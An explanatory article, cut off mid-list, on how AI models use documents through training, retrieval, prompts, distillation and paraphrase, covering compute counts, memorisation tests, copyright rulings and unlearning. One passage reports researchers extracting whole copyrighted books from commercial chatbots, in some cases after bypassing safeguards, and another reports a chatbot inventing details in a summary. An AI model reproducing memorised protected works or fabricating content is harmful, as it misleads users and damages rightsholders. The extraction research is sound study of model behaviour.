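# Training and inference-time use of AI models: where rules draw the line

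## Five ways a model can use a document

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. Developers train it by running huge quantities of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Once people start using the model, it can also draw on documents that were not in its training data, such as a news story that a search tool fetches or a user pastes in. Laws, contracts and safety rules usually treat training and use as different acts. Sidley's *Legal Implications in AI Development and Deployment*, a law firm's guide for companies, gives the common view. Training data changes the model, which generally keeps working if the developer later loses access to that data. "Grounding data", which a system fetches to answer a particular question, does not change the model and has to stay available.

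The line is clear enough in those two cases. It is less clear when one model's answers become another model's training data, or when a developer trains on a machine-written paraphrase. To keep the cases apart, suppose a regional newspaper publishes an 800-word article reporting that the city has closed a bridge after an engineer, named in the article, found cracks in the supports.

### Weights, passes and context

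A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a 2025 study of generative AI training, illustrates this with the function 2x + 5. Its structure is ax + b, with 2 and 5 as the adjustable numbers. Replacing them with 4 and 7 gives a different result for the same x. In a neural network, the kind of function behind current AI, engineers call these numbers parameters or weights. A modern model has billions of them, and they start out random. Text enters the model as tokens, which are code numbers for words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The bridge article is roughly 1,000 tokens long. The model outputs a list of probabilities, one for each token that might come next.

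A forward pass is one run of an input through the model. During training, the text contains the correct next token, so the training program can measure how far off each prediction was. The Copyright Office gives the example of a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training makes the token for "people" slightly more probable after "There are few", and does the same for every later token in the passage. To do this, the program runs a backward pass, which starts from the error at the output and calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase or a small decrease would have reduced that error. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in that direction and moves on to the next batch of text.

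Pre-training applies this procedure to a large and varied body of text, and many of a model's general abilities come from it. Fine-tuning continues the procedure on a smaller collection, such as legal documents or sample answers in the style the developer wants. Reinforcement learning needs no text to imitate. The model generates several answers to a question, a scoring program or a second model rates them, and the weights shift so that highly rated answers become more likely. All three stages are training because they change the weights. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability come increasingly from the stages after pre-training. Different companies can carry out different stages. Perplexity and Nvidia, for example, both further trained the Llama 3 weights that Meta had published. The Copyright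 Office warns that the word "training" alone can obscure which data someone used, for what purpose, and who did it.

Inference means running the model with its weights fixed. The text available to the model for one answer is its context, which may hold the developer's instructions, worked examples, fetched documents and the earlier conversation. Contexts have grown from 512 tokens in GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, to up to ten million in Meta's Llama 4. The bridge article would not have fit in GPT-1's context, while Llama 4's has room for ten thousand articles of that length. Although the weights don't change, a model can pick up a task or a fact from its context, which researchers call in-context learning. Theorists have shown that, for some model designs, adding context changes the output just as a particular change to the weights would.

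### Six operations per weight, or two

Rules that measure AI by computation count floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token and inference about 2.

In the forward pass, each weight multiplies one incoming number, and the program adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations. The backward pass has to find two things at each weight. It needs the weight's effect on the error, in order to change the weight, and it needs the incoming number's effect on the error, because an earlier layer of the network produced that number and its weights have to change as well. Each takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass costs four operations. *TESSERA v2* (2026) writes this out for a layer with n weights, where x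 is the input, W the table of weights, y the output and L the error:

- forward pass, y = xWᵀ: 2n FLOP
- effect of the input on the error, ∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂y)W: 2n FLOP
- effect of the weights on the error, ∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y)ᵀx: 2n FLOP

Inference stops after the first line. For a model with P weights, training on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × P × D operations, and running the model over D tokens takes about 2 × P × D. The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* use the training formula. In one worked example, a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. For a model of that size, one training pass over the bridge article would take about 23 trillion FLOP, and processing it once as context would take about 7.6 trillion. A system that fetches the article for three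 readers therefore uses about as much computation on it as one training pass would.

The rule is an approximation. It leaves out attention, the step that relates the tokens of a text to one another, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts separately. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, estimates that attention takes more compute than everything else in training only when a text is longer than eight times the model's internal width, or around 64,000 tokens for a large model. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, only those weights count. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made that adjustment for an older model. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the backward pass can take one to three times as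 much compute as the forward pass, but close to twice as much in deep networks with large batches.

Reinforcement learning departs further from the rule. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per weight per token for one common method, because a reference model also processes every answer, and 14 for another that trains an additional model alongside. It also includes methods that try out altered weights and score the results without a backward pass, at 2 FLOP. A backward pass is therefore good evidence of training, but training has to be defined by the change in the weights.

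### The article's five routes

Training uses the article to adjust the model's weights very slightly. A developer downloads the article, often as part of a bulk crawl of the web, then converts it, filters it, moves it to fast storage and loads it in batches, making copies along the way. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that cleaning sometimes removes the name of the author or owner. Large developers often keep the dataset for later models. The trained model may be able to reproduce the article, which researchers call memorisation, and this depends partly on whether the training data contains duplicates of the text. The developer can delete the file from the dataset, but no identifiable group of weights belongs to the article. To remove it from the weights, the developer has to retrain without it or attempt "unlearning", an adjustment meant to suppress what earlier training put there. The newspaper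 cannot do either itself. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded, and one version of Llama 3 had more than six million downloads in a month.

With retrieval, the article enters the model's context when someone asks a question. If a resident asks why the bridge is closed, the system searches for the article and adds its text to the prompt, and the model uses it to write an answer. The operator may have copied the article into its own database beforehand, or the system may fetch the page live. Both methods make copies. The copies from a live fetch can be short-lived, although many chat systems save the conversation, including the fetched text. The system also stores intermediate results for every token in the context to avoid computing them twice. How To Scale Your Model gives a figure of 512 kilobytes per token for an example model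 with 16 billion weights. For the bridge article, that is about half a gigabyte, far more than the article itself, but the system can delete these results after answering. The operator can delete the article from its database. If the system fetches pages live, the newspaper can take the page down, and later searches will no longer find it.

A user can also supply the article as an example. An editor pastes the bridge story and its summary into a prompt, adds a new story, and asks for a similar summary. The model processes the text in the same kind of forward pass as in retrieval, but here a person chose the text to demonstrate a task. The copy is in the prompt and then in the chat history, where the editor can usually delete it. The service provider may keep another copy, and some providers train on conversations unless the user opts out. The newspaper will rarely know that its article was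 used in any of these ways.

Distillation carries the article's influence into a second model. A developer trains a "student" on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger and more capable model. If the teacher's training data included the bridge article, its answers may repeat the article's facts, or even whole sentences it has memorised. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that such outputs expose the student to the teacher's training data. The student's developer may never have held the article, only the teacher's answers. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) studies a version in which the developer does need the original text, because the student trains on the same dataset as the teacher while matching the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Either way, the student has its own weights, so retraining the teacher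 without the article would leave the student unchanged.

The remaining way is to train on a paraphrase. A developer asks a generator model to rewrite the article, adds the result to a dataset and trains on that. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) prints an instruction that asks for a full article with the same content in the style of Wikipedia. The generators in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) also recast web pages as questions and answers. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call synthetic data a standard component of training and have released 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text. The synthetic dataset may contain none of the newspaper's sentences, but the closed bridge, the cracks and the engineer's name are still in it, and perhaps in the weights of the model trained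 on it. Whoever holds the dataset could remove the paraphrase, but a search for the newspaper's wording would probably miss it.

### Five questions about any use

A legislator, a judge or a company drafting a contract can set limits at any of several points along these routes. Five questions help distinguish those points.

1. Was something copied? Almost always, if only for a moment. US copyright law adds a condition, that a copy last for "more than transitory duration", so text held briefly in working memory may not count. The developer of a student model may be able to say that it never touched the article.

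2. Does it persist? Weights last until someone trains the model again, a database entry until someone deletes it, and a context possibly no longer than the answer. A use that leaves the weights alone can still leave a full copy in a log.

3. Can it be traced to its source? A retrieval system can record which page it fetched. Weights hold no such record. With paraphrases much depends on the instruction: the one in *KItCAT* (2026) requires the generator to keep the title, author or publication if the text mentions it, while the Wikipedia-style instruction has no such requirement.

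4. Can it be removed, and at what cost? The European Commission has accepted that the cost can be too high. Its guidelines excuse providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 from retraining or unlearning where, for instance, information about the training data is missing or recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers have to disclose and justify such cases.

5. Does it add capability? One article barely can. In the Commission's example model, the bridge story would be one part in 3.3 billion of the training text. Large collections do, and the form of the text matters as well as the amount. Niklaus and colleagues trained small models on good-quality web pages and got an average benchmark score of 11.82; when maths problems that a generator had written from the same collection replaced half of the text, the score was 15.31. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports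 that models trained only on rewritten versions of poor German web pages did as well as models trained on better originals.

### What the rules protect

Copyright protects original expression, which in the bridge article means its wording and arrangement. The owner's rights cover copying, distributing, performing, displaying and adapting that expression. Copyright does not protect facts or ideas, as Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) explains, so anyone may report that the bridge is closed. Copyright disputes begin with copying and then turn to exceptions, such as fair use in the United States or the text and data mining exception in the EU. A paraphrase can avoid the protected wording, but the U.S. Copyright Office notes that rewriting works while preparing a dataset may still involve the owner's right over adaptations.

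Data protection law protects the people that information describes, and the Commission calls the protection of personal data a fundamental right in its guidelines. The engineer has no stake in the newspaper's wording, but a paraphrase that keeps the engineer's name is still information about the engineer. Whether that information persists, and whether it can be traced and removed, matters more to the engineer than whether anyone copied a sentence.

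Safety rules protect the public from what a model can do, or help someone do, regardless of where its abilities came from. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to notify the Commission and take steps to make the models safe and secure. The Act uses training compute as one rough sign of which models carry that risk. The bridge article matters to such rules only if it helps, along with a great many others, to make a model capable of something dangerous.

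## Training: what weight updates keep, and whether that is a copy

A developer who trains on the bridge article makes ordinary digital copies of it, and lawyers argue mainly about whether an exception covers them. It is harder to decide whether the finished weights are a copy, because they contain no text file, yet some models can recite whole books. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled a week apart and reached opposite conclusions on whether a model was a copy of the works it was trained on. They disagreed partly because they had different evidence about what the weights held.

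### How one article spreads through the weights

During training, the program scores each prediction by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. The backward pass gives the slope of the error L for each weight w, written ∂L/∂w, and gradient descent moves the weight a small step down that slope:

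new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, is a small number that the developer sets. Practical training programs adjust the step size for each weight, but the principle is the same.

In a model that uses all its weights on every token, the bridge article moves nearly every weight by a tiny amount, because nearly every weight contributes to nearly every prediction. The article shares each step with other documents. If a batch holds four million tokens, the article supplies about one part in 4,000 of the error that the program is trying to reduce. The next batch then moves the same weights again, based on unrelated documents. A finished weight is its random starting value plus the sum of all these steps, and the program keeps only the total. Each step also depends on earlier ones, because the program calculates each slope at the weights they produced, so leaving out the article would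 slightly change every later step.

Most of what a model learns from the article, it could also learn from thousands of other news stories, such as that "the city has closed the" often comes before "bridge" or "road". But no general pattern predicts the engineer's name, so the model can reduce its error there only by keeping something specific to this story. One pass over one article will rarely achieve that. If 300 websites had printed the story from a news agency, though, training would push the weights slightly in the same direction 300 times. Duplication doesn't explain all memorisation. According to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, researchers still don't fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others.

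### Measuring what a model kept

The standard test of memorisation takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. The answer is yes or no. But models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the passage on one attempt and miss it on the next. Cooper and colleagues therefore measured how likely the exact continuation was, by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens:

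p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even a model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% will produce all 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and recorded how much of the book fell inside at least one extracted passage. The same method would require more than 400 overlapping tests for the bridge article.

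The study covered 14 models with published weights and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file sharing and that several developers used for training. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were large exceptions. The table shows how much of each of two novels the researchers could extract in pieces, at three minimum probabilities. Richard Kadrey, the author of *Sandman Slim*, is one of the writers who sued Meta over its Llama models.

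| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
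| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but that average hides the fact that it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers also tried to extract a whole book in one go, which is a stronger result than extracting it in 50-token pieces. Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly perfect copy of the book.

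A fluent model might produce the right words by chance. To check, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on Llama models with books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, the most likely passage had a probability 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a model not trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only famous lines found all over the web, such as verses from the King James Bible and a sentence from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. These results are good evidence that the method detects memorisation. They also mean that a recited passage doesn't show which copy the model learned it from, which matters to a newspaper whose story other sites have reprinted.

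Companies that offer chatbots add safeguards that published weights lack, including training to refuse and filters on what users see. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether they could extract books from four such systems in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. In the best run for each system, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They did not need to bypass safeguards first with Gemini or Grok. They also recovered nearly all of *1984* and of two out-of-copyright books from Claude. The *Harry Potter* run on Claude cost about $120.

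These were the extreme cases. The researchers chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorised, and most of their experiments still recovered 10% of the book or less. They also used different settings for each system, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies. All four models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current safeguards work. They do show that a commercial model can hold a long protected work almost complete. The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 may understate how much of the book its weights contained, because the system refused to continue after the first chapter.

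### Two courts on whether a model is a copy

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Helene Fischer's hit "Atemlos". ChatGPT had supplied the lyrics in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the models themselves contained reproductions of the lyrics. It compared the answers with the originals and found the matching text too long to be a coincidence. EU law protects authors against reproduction "by any means and in any form". The court saw no difference in principle between a text file and lyrics stored as probabilities across a model's weights, since a user could use a computer to make the words appear again.

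OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception. The court accepted that the exception covers copies a developer needs to assemble and analyse a dataset. It does not cover lyrics that remain in the model afterwards, the court held, because keeping them goes beyond analysis and harms the songwriters' ability to earn from their work. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, rather than the users who asked for them. OpenAI appealed. In a separate case, Like Company v Google, a Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training is itself reproduction.

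In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the act of training because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim over the outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. That left a claim about the model itself. British law forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", which includes some articles made abroad, if making them in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were such an article.

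On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, such as a file of weights. But she ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures and never had, even though its developer had copied pictures to train it. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The outcomes conflict, but both courts asked whether the protected works were in the weights. GEMA could point to nine sets of lyrics that the models recited in the Munich case, while Getty did not rest its London case on stored pictures. On the Munich court's reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter* and probably none of *Sandman Slim*, and most models would contain no copy of the bridge article. Joanna Smith's reasoning in the London case could allow a different result if a claimant proved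 memorisation. Whether a model is a copy can therefore be answered only for a particular model and a particular work.

Even then, a court would have to decide how easily a model must reproduce a work to count as a copy of it. Cooper and colleagues chose their threshold of one in a thousand to show that memorisation had occurred, and they accept that the law might reasonably demand more. An author loses little if it takes thousands of attempts to get a passage once. Calling a model a copy could have severe consequences, because courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. The same findings also make class actions harder for claimants, because a class action treats thousands of authors alike, and the weights may retain much more of some books than others.

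### What American judges have made of the act of training

In the United States, most of the argument has been about fair use. Judges weigh the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The first factor favours "transformative" uses, which give the material a new purpose or meaning.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on language models within two days of each other in June 2025. *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use*, a PYMNTS news report, quotes Judge William Alsup calling training "quintessentially transformative" in Bartz v. Anthropic. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's finished models retained compressed copies of the authors' books, and still found the training to be fair use. It helped Anthropic that the authors had not complained of infringing outputs and that the company's software filtered what users could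 see. On this reasoning, a copy in the weights does not decide the case, though it largely did in Munich.

Alsup analysed the use of books for training separately from Anthropic's library of pirated books, a distinction that EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* also stresses. He did not excuse the library as fair use, and he said that buying a book later would not undo the earlier piracy, although it might reduce the damages. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

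Judge Vince Chhabria, in Kadrey v. Meta, was more sympathetic to authors but still ruled against them. He thought that training on protected books without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works and weaken the incentive to write. But the plaintiffs offered too little evidence that this was happening to them, and they failed to show that Llama could reproduce their books. Meta's own tests extracted about 50 words at most, which fits the low figures for *Sandman Slim* in Cooper and colleagues' study. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in neither case had demonstrated substantial extraction, so a suit by an author whose novel Llama can reproduce from start to finish would differ on this point.

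The first ruling from a federal appeals court came on 29 September 2026 and went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court decision. ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court decisions, graded by how well they answered it. The contractor based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes. For each one, the trial judge found that the question followed the headnote so closely, and the court decision so loosely, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

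Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that Thomson Reuters's headnotes were original enough for protection and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. She also wrote that ROSS's system was "not a generative AI". It answered questions only with passages from existing court decisions, which nobody owns.

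At the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026) hearing in June, ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, told the judges that users never saw a headnote and that the company had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 22,400. The judges kept returning to ROSS's product. When Judge Bove asked how it differed from Westlaw for someone looking for a case, Davies conceded that "at some level, they're the same".

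The concession matched the court's eventual reasoning. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the opinion, sets out that reasoning. ROSS used the headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw, to help people find relevant law, so its use was "minimally transformative, at best". Putting a model between the headnotes and the product did not change the purpose. The judges distinguished older cases that had allowed programmers to copy software when they needed to in order to make programs work together. Using the headnotes was easier for ROSS but not necessary, since it had about ten million court decisions from which to write its own questions. To assess the effect on the market, the court looked at ROSS's plan to replace Westlaw.

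Reactions to the decision are divided. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use and criticises the court over merger, the doctrine that denies protection where an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, makes the argument stated in its title. Copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

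The ruling will probably apply most strongly where a developer trains on a publisher's work to make the same kind of product. If a rival news service trained a model on the newspaper's local reporting to sell local news to the same readers, the case would be much like ROSS. A general-purpose model trained on the bridge article among billions of other pages is closer to the model in Bartz. The American court would not have to begin by asking what the weights contain in either case.

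### Taking a document out again

Suppose the newspaper wins and a court orders the developer to remove the article. For the European Commission's example model, the reliable method, retraining without the article, would take more than three billion times as much computation as training on the article did. Developers who plan ahead can reduce that computation with techniques such as SISA, which divides the training data among several separately trained models so that only the one trained on the article has to be retrained. But a single large model trained on all the data learns more than separate models trained on parts of it, which makes SISA unattractive for frontier systems.

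Other methods alter the finished weights. Some run gradient descent in reverse to make the unwanted text less likely, while others find the weights that matter most to a particular fact and edit those. Both are difficult because the article shares its weights with everything else the model learned. A large change damages other abilities, while a small one may only make the text harder to extract. Knowing which training step the article caused doesn't help much either, because all the later steps built on it.

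Tests published in 2024 suggest that the unlearning methods of the time often hid information without deleting it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues found that methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge intact. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have unlearned, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on others. Newer methods may do better, but removal is still hard to prove. Cooper and colleagues found that longer prompts brought out passages that shorter ones had missed, so a model that fails to recite the article in one test may still recite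 it in another.

A filter is easier to build because it leaves the weights unchanged and blocks the text before it reaches the user. A company that runs its own model can keep the filter in place, but when a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.

### Regulating outputs or the act of training

In a paper published in June 2026, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, proposed that governments focus on what reaches the user, an approach that "would address outputs, not inputs". According to PYMNTS, Walker compares training on public web pages to an art student walking through a gallery, and says copyright disputes should be decided by whether a particular text or image copies an existing work. Under his approach, publishers who object to training could use robots.txt, a file that lists pages web crawlers should leave alone. Colorado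 has moved in a similar direction by revising its AI Act to deal with the effects of automated decisions, while California and the EU require developers to disclose information about their training data.

There is a practical case for a rule about outputs. The newspaper can compare a chatbot's answer with its article, but it has no access to the training data. Most documents leave no passage that anyone can recover, so the rule would direct attention to the few that do. The gallery comparison suits documents that leave no such passage fairly well, but it does not suit a model that can write out a novel from its first few words, particularly if the developer then publishes the weights. After that, nobody controls all the outputs, so copying can only be prevented before the release.

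Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take the opposite view, that nothing a developer does to a finished model can cure unlawful training. They argue that infringement is complete when the developer makes the unauthorised copy, just as a thief who returns the goods has still committed theft. They add that weights are stable files from which a machine can recover the work, so the weights may also be infringing copies. They conclude that the developer remains liable even if unlearning works perfectly, so that for every prompt the cleaned model gives the same output probabilities as one retrained without the disputed material.

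They are right about timing, and Alsup's treatment of the pirated library supports them. But they assume that training without permission infringes copyright. Where fair use applies, the copying was lawful when it happened, so there is no completed infringement to cure. The courts in Bartz and Kadrey reached that result for the training itself. Their second argument is sound for filters, which leave the memorised text in the weights, but much weaker for the perfect unlearning they assume. If a cleaned model answers every prompt exactly as if it had never been trained on the book, nobody can recover the book by prompting, and a claimant would have to find it in the weights some other way.

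The ROSS ruling is difficult for both sides. ROSS showed its users nothing that belonged to Thomson Reuters and still lost, so a rule confined to outputs would have missed the infringement. It lost because of what it was building and how it had obtained its questions, not because training always infringes. Those facts are available when a developer assembles its data, before any weights exist. A developer can measure memorisation, however, only once the model exists. If the weights will be published, the sensible time to measure it is before anyone downloads them.

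## Retrieval: documents fetched to answer a question

When a resident asks a chatbot about a local bridge, the chatbot can fetch a newspaper's article and use its contents in the answer, even if the newspaper has kept the article out of every training set. Fetching the article doesn't change the model's weights, but the answer gives the resident less reason to visit the newspaper's website. The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, Like Company v Google, is mostly about this kind of use, although two of its four questions concern training.

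### From web page to answer

The operator can do much of the work before anyone asks a question. A crawler, a program that follows links and downloads pages, fetches the bridge article. The operator strips out the menus and advertisements, cuts the text into passages, say four of 250 tokens each, and builds an index. Many systems use two kinds of index. A keyword index lists the passages in which each word appears, like the index of a book. The other kind uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often about a thousand per passage. A separate model computes them so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

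Suppose the resident asks, "Why can't I drive over the river?" The system computes an embedding for the question and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure treats the two lists, q and d, as directions in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

If each list had only two numbers, the question might be (0.6, 0.8), a passage from the bridge article (0.8, 0.6), and a football report (0.8, −0.6). The bridge passage would score 0.96 and the football report 0. The question contains neither "bridge" nor "closed", so a keyword index could easily have missed the article.

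The system copies the text of the best few passages into the context, next to the question. The model runs its forward passes and writes an answer, and the software adds links to the pages. Some systems keep no store of their own and instead send the question to a search engine and download the results.

| Step | What the system copies | How long the copy usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | The whole page | Until the operator deletes or replaces it |
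| Index | The passages and a list of their words | As long as the index |
| Embed | One list of numbers per passage | As long as the index |
| Search | The best-matching passages, in working memory | Seconds |
| Insert in the context | The same passages, inside the prompt | Until the answer is complete, or as long as the chat log |
| Run the model | Intermediate results for every token | Seconds, or up to hours if the operator reuses them |
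| Answer | Any wording that the model repeats | As long as the user or the provider keeps the chat |
| Cite | The title, the link and sometimes a snippet | As long as the answer |

Embeddings raise, on a smaller scale, the question that the Munich and London courts faced about weights. The bridge article is about 5 kilobytes of text. Its embeddings are four lists of 1,024 numbers that a person can't read, and at four bytes per number they take up about 16 kilobytes. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to reconstruct text from embeddings and recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. Longer passages are harder to recover, but an operator that deletes the text and keeps the embeddings may not have got rid of the article.

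If the operator deletes both, the article is gone from the system. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) tested whether replacing the stored text would change a model's answers in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the technique its name. They built one index from a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a 2018 copy, then asked the same model who held 82 political offices that had changed hands in between. With the matching index, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's index, it got 12% or fewer right. Replacing the index changed the model's answers without any training, whereas unlearning often leaves the unwanted information in the weights.

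### The singer, the dolphins and the four questions

Like Company publishes Hungarian news websites that carry advertising and have no paywall. In July 2023 one of them reported that a singer called Kozsó still dreamed of bringing dolphins to an aquarium beside Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot, first named Bard and now Gemini, to summarise that article. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the answer described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres, and added that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article, and the figures are inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

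Like Company sued Google Ireland in a Hungarian court. It relied on Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, not on copyright in its articles. Article 15 gives press publishers a newer right to control the "online use" of their publications by internet services. The right covers both copying a publication and making it available to the public, but not the use of single words or "very short extracts".

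The Hungarian judges put four questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) prints them in full; in short, they are:

1. Does a chatbot communicate a work to the public when its answer displays text partly identical to a publisher's page, and long enough for Article 15 to protect? If so, does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word?
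2. Is training a language model an act of reproduction?
3. If it is, does the text and data mining exception cover it?
4. When a user's instruction matches or refers to a press article, and the answer displays all or part of that article, has the provider of the chatbot reproduced it?

Like Company argued that the answer showed Gemini had accessed its article. It said that permission for a search engine to list its pages did not allow a chatbot to retell them. Google replied that its answers reached no new public, since anyone could already read the articles online. It also said that the extracts were too short to count, that exceptions for temporary copies and for data mining would cover any copying, and that most of the dolphin answer was "hallucination", meaning the model had made it up.

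The training questions did not fit these facts well. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called it highly improbable that the alleged infringement came from copies made in training. The user had also named the website and asked for one of its articles. The Hungarian court described the technology unclearly, saying that Gemini is neither a database nor a retrieval system but that it collects data through Google Search. After the hearing, Guadamuz (2026) wrote in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* that training and retrieval are two acts and need separate analysis. Hong reported for Courthouse News that when a judge asked about memorisation at the hearing, Google's lawyer said that nobody could rule it out completely but that there was no evidence of it in this case.

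### What the Advocate General proposed

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union independently before its judges decide a case, treated training and retrieval separately in his opinion of 3 November 2026. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), sets out his main conclusions. He advised the judges to reject the two training questions as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. In his view, retrieval is an "online use" of a press publication but training is not, so Article 15 would not apply to training.

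Szpunar went on to discuss training anyway, though he warned in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional. He wrote that training involves reproduction, but that the text and data mining exception generally permits it. In *EuGH-Gutachten*, Cornelißen (2026) highlights two limits: the developer needs lawful access to the works, which rules out using pirate libraries or getting around technical locks, and it must respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar's general rule is compatible with the Munich ruling, which refused the exception only for lyrics that stayed in the model. Like Company had no comparable evidence that its articles had stayed in a model.

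For retrieval, Szpunar began with the difference between facts and expression. Article 15 protects a publisher's investment in producing an article, he reasoned, without giving the publisher a monopoly on the news. A chatbot that retrieves an article can therefore infringe the reproduction right in either of two ways:

- it gains access to the article unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall or an effective technical block on scraping
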